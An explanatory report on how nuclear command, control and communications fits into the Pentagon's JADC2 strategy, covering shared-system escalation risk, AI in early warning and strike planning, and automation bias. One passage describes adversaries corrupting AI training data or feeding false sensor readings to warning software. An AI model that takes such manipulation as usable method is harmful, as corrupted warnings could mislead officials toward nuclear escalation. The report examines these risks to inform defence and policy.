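# Nuclear command, control and communications in the Pentagon's JADC2 strategy: shared systems, escalation and AI

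## What the strategy says about nuclear command, and how far integration has gone

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures and equipment that the United States uses to detect a nuclear attack, let the president decide how to respond, and send orders to its nuclear forces. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for linking the sensors, data and commanders of all the military services so that they can act on shared information faster than an enemy can. The Pentagon published a summary of its JADC2 strategy in March 2022. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with JADC2. It is hard to tell from public documents how far this work has gone, partly because the Pentagon classified the nuclear detail and partly because it lacks a working measure of progress on JADC2 as a whole.

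### How nuclear command works

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and NC3 exists to keep that authority usable before, during and after an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track the missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the warning system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, to produce the assessment that goes to the president and military leaders. The president confers with advisers, if necessary from an airborne command post, and any order to use weapons goes out to missile silos, bombers and submarines as a coded message. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, so the whole sequence may have to take less time than that.

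The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of nuclear policy, contains a list of five essential functions:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterising it;
- adaptive nuclear planning;
- conferencing among decision-makers;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces.

Most of that list concerns information and deliberation. Launch is a small part of what the system does, which affects what "integrating" the system would mean.

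*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard for nuclear command and control as "always/never". Military operators must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, whatever the conditions, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. The two demands are in tension, since anything that makes a valid order easier to execute may do the same for a false one.

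The hardware for nuclear command was built piece by piece over decades. The United States and Canada finished a line of radars against Soviet bombers in 1957, the Air Force added warning satellites in the 1970s, and the last significant upgrade dates from the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across several services and commands. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has had operational command of all of them since 2018.

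Much of this equipment is now due for replacement, including the warning satellites, the hardened communications satellites and the airborne command posts. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimates that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that $154 billion of this is for command, control, communications and early warning. Of that $154 billion, $79 billion is for modernisation.

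Nuclear and conventional forces already shared much of their NC3 hardware before JADC2 began in 2019, and any account of integration has to start from that overlap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) that some NC3 systems are specific to the nuclear mission but most are dual-use, meaning they also support conventional missions. For example, the hardened Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry communications for both kinds of force, and some of the radars that warn of a nuclear attack also serve missile defence.

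### The strategy and its one sentence on nuclear forces

JADC2 began in 2019 to address a routine problem in operations centres, where analysts typically read data from several systems on several screens and retype it into another system. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) calls this the "swivel chair" approach. The Pentagon's early slogan for JADC2 was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now regard that idea as unrealistic. JADC2 is now a concept meant to guide what the services buy and how they connect it. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name to include allies, changing the abbreviation to CJADC2.

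The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions. To "sense" is to collect data from every domain (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), combine it and share it. To "make sense" is to analyse the data, so that commanders understand the situation and can predict what an adversary will do. To "act" is to decide and to get the decision out to the forces. The five lines of effort are then the work that should make this possible:

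1. Data: common standards, tags and interfaces, so that authorised users can find and read what others have collected.
2. People: training, doctrine and organisation, including the use of AI tools by commanders and staffs.
3. Technology: communications networks, planning tools and a shared picture of the battle.
4. Nuclear command: the integration of NC3 with JADC2.
5. Partners: the exchange of information with allies.

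The Pentagon explains the data line with a paragraph and six objectives, and gives the people line three paragraphs. Under the nuclear line it printed one sentence: "Where appropriate, the JADC2 approach will collaborate and integrate with Nuclear C2 and Communications." (C2 is command and control.)

The public strategy's single sentence on nuclear command is deliberately brief. Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall, who led the project on the Joint Staff, said in April 2021 that the strategy would have classified and unclassified versions, and that details of nuclear command would be the main omission from the unclassified one (Defense One, *JADC2 Strategy Nearing Completion, Official Says*, 2021). The brevity is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon had thought little about the matter, but it leaves the Pentagon's intentions unclear. "Where appropriate" could cover anything from a common radio standard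 to a common data network, and the public text does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

The summary does not specify whether two other passages cover nuclear forces, but both would matter for nuclear command if they did. In the discussion of "make sense", the Department of Defense plans to use AI and machine learning to "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle", with machines passing sensor data directly to one another. Under the line of effort on people, it expects such tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". A commander would receive permission in advance for a package of actions and could use it once a specified event occurred, without asking again.

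The public strategy is ambiguous about whether the bundled authorities extend to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon names the joint force commander, the officer who runs a military campaign, as the main beneficiary of the effort, and a pre-approved authority to use nuclear weapons would be hard to reconcile with the president's sole authority. But the networks under the technology line have to meet the needs of the "National Command Authority", a term for the president and the secretary of defense, and the Pentagon wants the bundled authorities to speed decisions "from the strategic level to the tactical edge". The public strategy is most likely meant for conventional war, with the nuclear case left to the classified text. However, NC3 also includes warning and planning, and the public wording doesn't rule out faster software for those functions.

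### The official case for integration

Adm. Charles Richard, then the head of STRATCOM, defended the overlap between conventional and nuclear command before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 March 2022, according to the trade publication C4ISRNet. He said the military does not always try to keep the two apart because it cannot: "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that." He also said conventional networks give the nuclear side redundancy and resilience. If an attack cut one link, an order might still travel over another. But he added that certain parts of nuclear command have to meet a higher standard than ordinary command and control, and that the Pentagon must identify those parts and hold them to it.

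The historical point is sound, and GAO's 2017 finding supports it. But the fact that two kinds of force use the same satellite does not show that they should also share databases and the software that interprets them.

The redundancy argument depends on when the extra links would have to work. GAO distinguishes the parts of NC3 that support daily operations before a nuclear event from the parts that provide survivable communications through a nuclear war. Conventional networks can add to the former. It is less certain that they would add much after nuclear explosions, which produce an electromagnetic pulse, and this is presumably one reason for Richard's higher standard. Sharing a network also creates a risk, because an enemy in a conventional war has more reason to attack it if it carries nuclear orders.

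Richard was also pleased that "a subset" of the JADC2 work served nuclear command, which confirms that the fourth line of effort involved some work in 2022. He did not identify the subset in the testimony as reported.

### What the Pentagon has done since

In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had a first working version of CJADC2. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, traced the progress to the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs with live data. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting methods from one of the experiments. But the office groups its objectives under collaboration between commands, finding and striking targets, and sharing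 data with allies, and does not treat nuclear command as a separate focus area.

GAO audited CJADC2 from December 2022 to April 2025, covering all eleven combatant commands, and found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide investment in it or to track progress towards its goals. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to those goals. The Pentagon did have a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans for 2027 and 2030 and, from October 2024, a document setting out twelve functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. These include generating courses of action and selecting the best one. None of the twelve, as GAO lists them, is specifically nuclear. GAO concluded that these documents, most of which have classified elements, did not amount to a framework.

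The audit mentions nuclear command only briefly. GAO listed the "Nuclear Command and Control System" in a table of large efforts that could benefit CJADC2, alongside the Army's, Navy's and Air Force's own networking projects, and found that the extent to which these efforts contribute "is not clear". It found the same for a group of projects run by the combatant commands, including STRATCOM's Global Data Integration, a service that supplies data, analytics and communications to other commands and the military departments. These findings are weak evidence about the fourth line of effort, because GAO did not assess it separately. They suggest that the Pentagon could not show auditors how the nuclear system fits into CJADC2, though some work may still have been done.

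Some of the obstacles GAO found probably affect nuclear systems more than others, although GAO does not make the comparison. Command data tends to be highly classified, and the military departments can set a classification but lack the authority to move data from one level to another. Officials described this as a cause of some of the longest delays in sharing data. Neither the team in charge of CJADC2 nor the digital office can change those rules. GAO made three recommendations, which covered a framework, sharing lessons from experiments, and addressing such obstacles. The Pentagon accepted two and partly accepted the one on the framework, replying that its existing process for managing groups of programmes would meet the need once it matured. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three as open.

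By then CJADC2 had come to centre on a single product, the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that commanders use to view and work with data from many sources. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme with stable funding by the end of September, and the 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that a Pentagon official, when asked, did not directly clarify the state of CJADC2 integration across the commands. The article does not discuss nuclear command.

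The 2022 summary made a cross-functional team, with senior members from across the department, responsible for carrying out the strategy. The digital office, which co-chaired the team at the time of GAO's audit, now sits under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. Andrew Mapes, an official in that office, described the change in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) as a signal that applied AI is a priority. How the move affects the team, or whoever leads its nuclear line of effort, is not public.

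### Joint planning and joined networks

STRATCOM's March 2026 statement describes exercises in conventional-nuclear integration, which means planning and practicing operations in which conventional and nuclear forces follow a single plan, for instance when a commander has to keep fighting a regional war under the threat of nuclear attack. This is different from the fourth line of effort, despite the similar name. Staffs can plan together over entirely separate networks, using liaison officers and a telephone, and two forces that never plan together can still share a satellite for decades. The exercises show that the military is preparing to use both kinds of force in the same campaign. They are not evidence that anyone has connected NC3 to CJADC2's data systems, although commanders who plan together will presumably want to see the same data.

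Golden Dome, the Trump administration's programme for a missile shield over the United States, comes closer to joining the networks. In its statement, STRATCOM links the programme to its own mission. Vice Adm. Richard Correll had already done so as the nominee to lead the command, stressing in testimony covered by The War Zone's *Golden Dome Missile Shield Key To Ensuring Nuclear Second Strike Capability* that a key purpose of the shield is to secure the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In February 2026, Gen. Gregory Guillot, who commands the defence of North America, said that the command and control built for Golden Dome would also be useful to joint forces in other regions, and that much of the architecture would help the US military as a whole (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 2026).

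Neither officer was describing JADC2's nuclear line of effort, but missile defence already shares radars with nuclear warning. If the Pentagon builds Golden Dome as Guillot describes it, data from those radars could enter the same command software used for conventional operations abroad.

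## How shared nuclear and conventional systems could cause escalation

When nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars and networks, each gets more links for less money. But an enemy who attacks those systems to win a conventional war will also damage nuclear command. Analysts call a nuclear command system "entangled" if it also serves conventional operations, if non-nuclear weapons can disable it, or both. The danger is inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step it did not intend as escalation and the other responds as though it were. The Global Challenges Foundation, in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), describes the trend towards entanglement as arguably more concerning than the integration of AI into nuclear command.

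### Acton's argument

James Acton's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018) is the most prominent statement of the danger. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side's conventional forces would depend on satellites, ground radars and communications aircraft to find targets, get warning and pass orders. The opponent would therefore have good reason to attack these systems, and the doctrines of all three countries put growing weight on doing so. Some of the same systems also carry nuclear orders or warn of nuclear attack. Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike meant to weaken conventional operations that also weakens nuclear command. The victim would have to guess whether the attacker intended to weaken its nuclear command.

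Anti-satellite weapons, cyberweapons and precise long-range munitions have made such attacks easier. Digital equipment has made nuclear command vulnerable to hacking, and the United States reduced its backup systems after the Cold War to save money. Many of the systems at risk are in space or far from any likely battlefield, which Acton thinks is why analysts overlooked them.

An incidental attack could lead to escalation in three ways, the first of which is "misinterpreted warning". Suppose Russia is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences are shooting many of them down with the help of the US early-warning system. Russia attacks that system to get more missiles through. But the United States would also need the system to intercept a small nuclear strike on its own territory, so officials in Washington could mistakenly conclude that Russia was preparing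 for such a strike.

The example depends on what each sensor is used for. In *For Better or For Worse* (2019), Acton judged that only one American ballistic-missile warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was then likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles. Other radars would also play a part if conventional missiles had longer ranges. Russian contributors to *Entanglement* (2017), which Acton edited, thought selective strikes on radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska were feasible but could cause escalation.

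The second pathway is the closing of the "damage-limitation window". In a nuclear war, the United States would try to limit the harm to itself by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight. It would need surveillance to find mobile launchers and early warning to direct its interceptors. If China began to degrade those systems during a conventional war, American leaders might fear that they would be unable to limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear, and feel pressure to act while they still could. They could feel this pressure even if they understood China's motive correctly, so better intelligence about intentions would not remove it.

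"Crisis instability" is the most likely pathway to escalation when the United States is the attacker. China or Russia might interpret American strikes on its dual-use systems as the start of a campaign to disarm it. It could then disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, which Washington might see as preparation to attack. The pressure to act would be greater on a country that plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, because that plan fails without working sensors. In 2019, Acton thought China was considering such a plan.

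Acton thinks the United States is more likely to respond with a nuclear threat, or with conventional strikes deep inside Russia or China against the weapons attacking its satellites, than to go straight to nuclear use. Either response could widen a war that both sides had tried to keep limited. American policy adds to the danger, since in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review the United States threatened to consider nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command. Defence officials have since described an attack on NC3 as highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service.

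In a study for STRATCOM, *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, Bahney and Péczeli (2021) similarly argue that shared command systems are a greater danger than bombers or missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Cyberattacks and satellite jamming would tempt both sides early in a crisis, because they are often reversible, cause no direct casualties and are hard for outsiders to see. These attacks could therefore damage nuclear command before anyone had fired a missile.

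### The reply from RAND

Snyder and Blanc (2023), in *Unraveling Entanglement*, consider these fears overstated. They work at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, commissioned the study. The command has a financial interest in the conclusion because it would have to pay for separate systems, though that does not make the argument wrong.

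Snyder and Blanc first point out that the United States never fully separated nuclear from conventional command during the Cold War. It had a few specialised nuclear systems, but large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons relied on general-purpose communications. Snyder and Blanc found no evidence that planners considered entanglement when choosing command systems. Planners mainly worried about whether the systems would survive a nuclear war.

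Separation also has physical limits. Radars and satellites generally cannot tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one, so a warning system will serve both nuclear and conventional purposes whatever its owner intends. Without continuous and intrusive inspections, the United States also could not prove to an adversary that a "nuclear-only" network carried no conventional traffic. Snyder and Blanc conclude that the risk of escalation depends on how many systems the two forces share, which ones, and how engineers connect them. They also conclude that good design can keep the risk manageable.

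Snyder and Blanc's history shows that the United States did not keep nuclear and conventional command apart in the past, but this damages Acton's case less than it seems to. His case rests mainly on the new vulnerability of shared systems, and Snyder and Blanc accept that conventional weapons can now threaten nuclear command in ways that were impossible in the Cold War. The longer RAND study behind their history is not available to the general public. The point about verification is stronger, and Bahney and Péczeli take it further. If an adversary wrongly believed that a nuclear-only satellite also helped conventional forces, it might attack the satellite, and the victim would have more reason to fear a nuclear strike than if the satellite had been dual-use.

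Snyder and Blanc also concede a good deal:

- Redundancy lowers the stakes of attacking any single system, so an enemy has less reason to hold back.
- Systems without protection against nuclear effects could invite a limited nuclear attack. An enemy might use a nuclear weapon to disable the networks behind American conventional forces.
- US leaders might be unable to tell whether an attack was aimed at nuclear command, or an unexpected pattern of failures might surprise them into escalating too early.
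- Signals become less clear. An enemy that spares a nuclear-only satellite shows restraint, and one that attacks it sends an unmistakable message. With a shared satellite, both messages are blurred.

These concessions cover much of what worries Acton. The two sides differ mainly over how far engineering and planning can contain the risk.

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject more of the theory. They argue that it wrongly assumes leaders who fear for their nuclear weapons must "use them or lose them", when leaders almost always have other options. They also examine the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and find no case in which dual-capable systems led to nuclear escalation. Their argument is stronger against crisis instability than against the lesser steps that Acton considers more likely, such as threats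 and deeper conventional strikes. The historical record is a limited guide, since no nuclear power has yet attacked another's missile-warning satellites in a conventional war.

A more recent case partly fits the sceptics' view. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed at least ten Russian strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, some of which served nuclear command, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has none, so Russian leaders had no reason to read the raid as the start of a nuclear strike. The pathways Acton describes require an attacker who could follow up with a nuclear strike.

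### When extra links help

JADC2 would give commanders more ways to move data and orders. The risk from any shared system is roughly the chance that an enemy attacks it multiplied by the chance that the attack leads to escalation. Extra links make escalation after an attack less likely, because losing one link matters less, but Snyder and Blanc acknowledge that extra links may also make an attack more likely. Snyder, Blanc and Acton do not quantify either chance, so the net effect is a matter of judgement.

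The benefit also depends on whether the links fail independently. For example, suppose three links each have a 30 per cent chance of failing under attack. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is under 3 per cent. If all three also pass through one data centre with a 10 per cent chance of failing, that chance rises to about 12 per cent, and adding more links through the same centre cannot bring it below 10 per cent. Adm. Richard's redundancy argument therefore holds only for routes that do not share a weak point.

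Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, theorizes that the most likely route to nuclear use depends on how the network is structured and whether nuclear and conventional forces share it.

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyberattack, least efficient, most expensive |

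Accidental use here means a launch that no government chose, for instance after a misunderstood order. Deliberate use is most likely against a separate network with few hubs, because an attacker can be confident about what it is hitting and how long the damage will last. Separation therefore also has a danger, which supports RAND's doubts about it. These hypotheses come from network theory, and nobody has tested them against a real nuclear crisis.

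The United States has more warning and surveillance sensors than it once did, so losing any one matters less, but Schneider finds that the centres that process their data are becoming fewer and larger. JADC2's new communications networks add paths for data, while its shared data and common software, such as Maven, may concentrate processing in fewer places. There is no public evidence that Maven handles nuclear warning data. If a similar system did, an enemy would have a strong reason to attack it in a conventional war, and a successful attack would deprive the United States of nuclear warning as well as targeting data.

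Between 2017 and 2019 the Air Force made a series of decisions that would partly separate nuclear from non-nuclear satellites. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, attribute these decisions to acquisition reforms and bureaucracy more than to strategy. Separate satellites should make signals clearer, but much of that benefit would be lost if their data ran through a shared hub on the ground.

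### Cyberattack and commercial satellites

Shared networks also give an enemy more ways in. An intruder who could not reach a nuclear system directly might reach a less protected conventional network connected to it. It is not publicly known how well the Pentagon's safeguards would stop this. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack, and in the defence act for 2024 it ordered the Pentagon to base cyber defences on known threats. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) suggests that limiting the risk may mean giving up some nuclear capabilities. For JADC2, that could mean refusing some connections that commanders would find useful.

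Hackers would find it hard to shut down a data centre for long, since it should have generators and other backups. Schneider considers false or altered data more dangerous. Even a small manipulation could lead operators to distrust everything the system shows them when they have little time to check it. This would be worst if forces were already on high alert. Studies of past cyber operations and war games offer some reassurance, as they have mostly found that cyberattacks do not make crises more violent. People have also tended to treat nuclear false alarms with caution.

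Commercial satellites could also add capacity, and the Pentagon has looked to commercial systems for future NC3 improvements. In *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, Ayala Arboleda (2026) writes that no satellite believed to carry launch orders or give early warning of missiles is now in low Earth orbit, where private companies run constellations of thousands of satellites. This may change, as the Space Force plans to move missile warning towards larger numbers of satellites in low and medium orbits, and private constellations could one day host nuclear communications.

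A large constellation is hard to destroy one satellite at a time, but a nuclear explosion in space could affect many satellites at once. In an Atlantic Council report, *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Hays and Mineiro (2024) warn that the Pentagon may not give nuclear requirements enough priority as it shifts to many satellites. According to SpaceNews, they want low-orbit satellites that support nuclear command to resist radiation. That would address RAND's concern about unhardened systems, but commercial operators have little reason to pay for it on their own.

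The military increasingly buys satellite services from companies that keep control of the satellites, and Ayala Arboleda warns that these companies could be caught in an escalating conflict. Klein, in *Countering Russian Escalation in Space*, considers it highly plausible that Russia would contemplate attacking commercial satellites in a war. If one of those satellites also carried nuclear messages, Russia might not know, and the attack would be incidental in Acton's sense.

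### Proposed remedies

The analysts' proposed remedies overlap more than their arguments do. Acton wants one senior Pentagon official, probably the undersecretary for policy, to make sure that war plans and purchases take account of inadvertent escalation. Bahney and Péczeli propose teams in the American, Russian and Chinese military staffs that could object to risky plans and advise leaders in a crisis. Snyder and Blanc want the military to work out how command systems would degrade under attack and tell leaders in advance, so that a pattern of failures does not surprise a president. They also say that decisions about signalling should be made above the level of a single service. All of these remedies require someone to know which systems nuclear command depends on, and GAO's findings on CJADC2 are not encouraging on that point.

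The technical proposals also have drawbacks. Bahney and Péczeli suggest warning satellites with sensors too coarse to help much in a conventional fight. An adversary could observe that limit, which makes it more believable than a promise. But the idea would be hard to reconcile with Golden Dome, because missile defence needs good tracking data. They also suggest placing small nuclear transponders on many satellites built for other purposes. No single loss would then cut off nuclear orders, but attacks on many more satellites would affect nuclear command.

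Agreements with Russia and China are further off. Acton lists a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, to protect the most important dual-use satellites, and a norm against cyber interference with command systems. He expected both to be very hard to define and carry out, and thought in 2019 that even serious talks about the risk would be a breakthrough.

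## Where AI could enter the path to a nuclear decision, and how it could mislead

A shared system can disturb nuclear command if an enemy attacks it or if the data it carries is wrong. AI now processes more of the system's data. Analysts disagree about how much AI the nuclear system itself contains. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Two months earlier, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, had judged it highly likely that integration was already under way in the United States. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but those laboratories do not run the warning system or send launch orders.

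The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI, since nuclear command has used automation from the start. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) states that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

### From sensor to launch order

The early-warning system turns satellite and radar readings into an assessment for the president, and computers have long done the first sorting. According to Hays, software could pick out the infrared signature of a missile's plume from background clutter by the 1970s. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the early-warning software as rule-based, with human operators checking its results. They also describe a newer tool, Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for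 NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

Other warning tools are in development or planned. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Such tools could pass on a false alarm or filter out a real launch.

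Planners use intelligence on targets, the state of American forces and the president's aims to produce strike options. Saltini and colleagues report that software already tracks the readiness of nuclear forces and displays options with their consequences. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled tools to support decisions. He wanted to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further by continually generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence changes, though they infer this from official hints. A president can reject a bad option on the list but is unlikely to ask for a good one that the software left off, so that kind of mistake would be hard to notice.

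The president, the defense secretary and senior commanders then discuss the assessment and the options in a series of conference calls. They first weigh the warning, then coordinate a response if the launch looks real, and finally oversee the sending of orders. AI has no publicly documented role in these calls, but Hays suggests that it could model how a crisis might escalate and simulate an adversary's reactions. Nobody on the call could check such a forecast of a foreign leader's behaviour in time. AI could also affect the calls from outside, since an enemy could use it to fabricate audio or video of a leader's statements, as Shanahan warns.

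Once the president decides, software helps compose the coded order. In 2025, Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for sending it, TWZ reported. A bad choice could delay a valid order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never standard. The military now limits that danger by sending the order over several routes at once, including low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. AI routing would be riskier if it replaced these parallel transmissions than if it supplemented them.

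AI has less dangerous uses in the remaining function, managing the forces. For example, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III missile maintenance, which now depends on 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*.

### The route through conventional data

JADC2 could bring AI into a nuclear decision even if NC3 itself contained none. Suppose that in a conventional war, image-recognition software in the battle network labels a column of vehicles as mobile missile launchers. An analyst puts the label in an intelligence summary, a commander uses the summary in a briefing, and officials on a nuclear conference call hear that the enemy is dispersing its launchers. The officials are not told how uncertain the identification was, and they may not know that software made it. This could happen without any technical link between Maven and NC3,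 because people would pass the information along in summaries and briefings.

Shanahan considers this kind of indirect integration all but certain. He also worries about language models, because text that a staff officer generates for an ordinary purpose can end up in nuclear planning without being marked as AI-generated. Errors could also compound if one model's output became another's input. The danger would be greatest after an attack on a dual-use radar or satellite. Acton expects officials to struggle to judge whether such an attack is preparation for a nuclear strike, and software could already have labelled it as such.

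In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Agahi links the dangers of unverified AI assessments to the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The cause of the strike is contested. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

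### Why the output could be wrong

Machine-learning software needs examples to learn from, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack. Missile tests, space launches and regional wars provide data on what a launch looks like, so software may become good at detecting one. Judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack requires political and military context, which Agahi thinks AI systems may lack. Engineers can train the software on simulated attacks, but it will then reproduce the assumptions behind the simulations.

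An enemy could also corrupt the data, either by tampering with training examples long before a crisis so that the software misjudges one particular pattern, or by feeding false readings to a working system. Corrupted data may be harder to notice than a broken sensor because the output can look normal. Neuman said that if the data is corrupted, the military cannot tell whether the output is sound. He concluded that a human must stay in the loop, but the human would need another source of information to do better than the software.

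The shortage of time makes each of these problems worse. With an hour, an analyst could trace a suspicious result back to the original sensor, but a missile attack would leave less than half an hour in total, and only minutes if it came from a nearby submarine. Shanahan warns that leaders might have no chance to ask what part AI had played in the intelligence they were given.

### Two sensors and one mistake

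The main protection against a false warning is dual phenomenology, which requires two sensors that use different physics to confirm an attack. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud may fool an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. This works because the two are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. Passing both sets of data through the same software may make a shared error more likely.

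Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters:

P(attack | two alarms) = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the chance of an attack before any alarm, *d* is the chance that both sensors detect a real attack, and *f* is the chance that both give a false alarm when there is no attack. As an illustration, let *p* be 1 in 100,000, *d* be 98 per cent, and each sensor's false-alarm rate be 1 in 1,000. A single alarm would then mean only about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

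If the sensors' errors are independent, *f* is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million, and two alarms mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. If shared software links the errors so that one false alarm makes the second 10 per cent likely, *f* rises to 1 in 10,000. The chance of attack then falls to about 9 per cent, although operators would see the same two alarms.

Engineers could accidentally create such a link by training the software for both sensors on the same simulated attacks. They could also build a program that combines the data and treats a faint radar echo as a missile because the satellite has just reported one, which would count the satellite's report twice.

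The result also depends on how likely officials thought an attack was before any alarm. In a crisis, they might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and even the linked alarms would then imply about a 91 per cent chance of attack. They would base their starting estimate partly on intelligence about the enemy's movements, which AI in the conventional network may have helped to produce. A mistake in that intelligence could make a false alarm much more convincing.

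A false alarm in 1979 shows the value of being able to check the sensors separately. A training tape at NORAD caused a false warning of a Soviet missile attack. The fault was in the computers, not the sensors, and officials did not go on to convene a missile attack conference.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Keeping a human in the loop protects against software errors only if the human notices them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. These participants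 changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew a little about AI were more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice than those who knew nothing or a great deal.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the public in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice much more often, in about 44 per cent of trials for cadets and 45 per cent for the public, though some participants may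 have just trusted their first answer.

The cadets' results are mildly encouraging but a weak guide to a nuclear alert. The participants had nothing at stake and were looking at pictures of aircraft, which they could check by eye. A president cannot check a radar track that way. The experiment also could not measure what happens when software misses an attack and people do nothing because no alarm sounded. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A good warning system is almost always right, so its operators get little practice in doubting it.

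People can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Hays uses the same case to warn that automation can leave too little time to deliberate. The two readings are compatible, and in both, having a human in the loop was not enough to prevent the shootdown.

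### Language models in simulated crises

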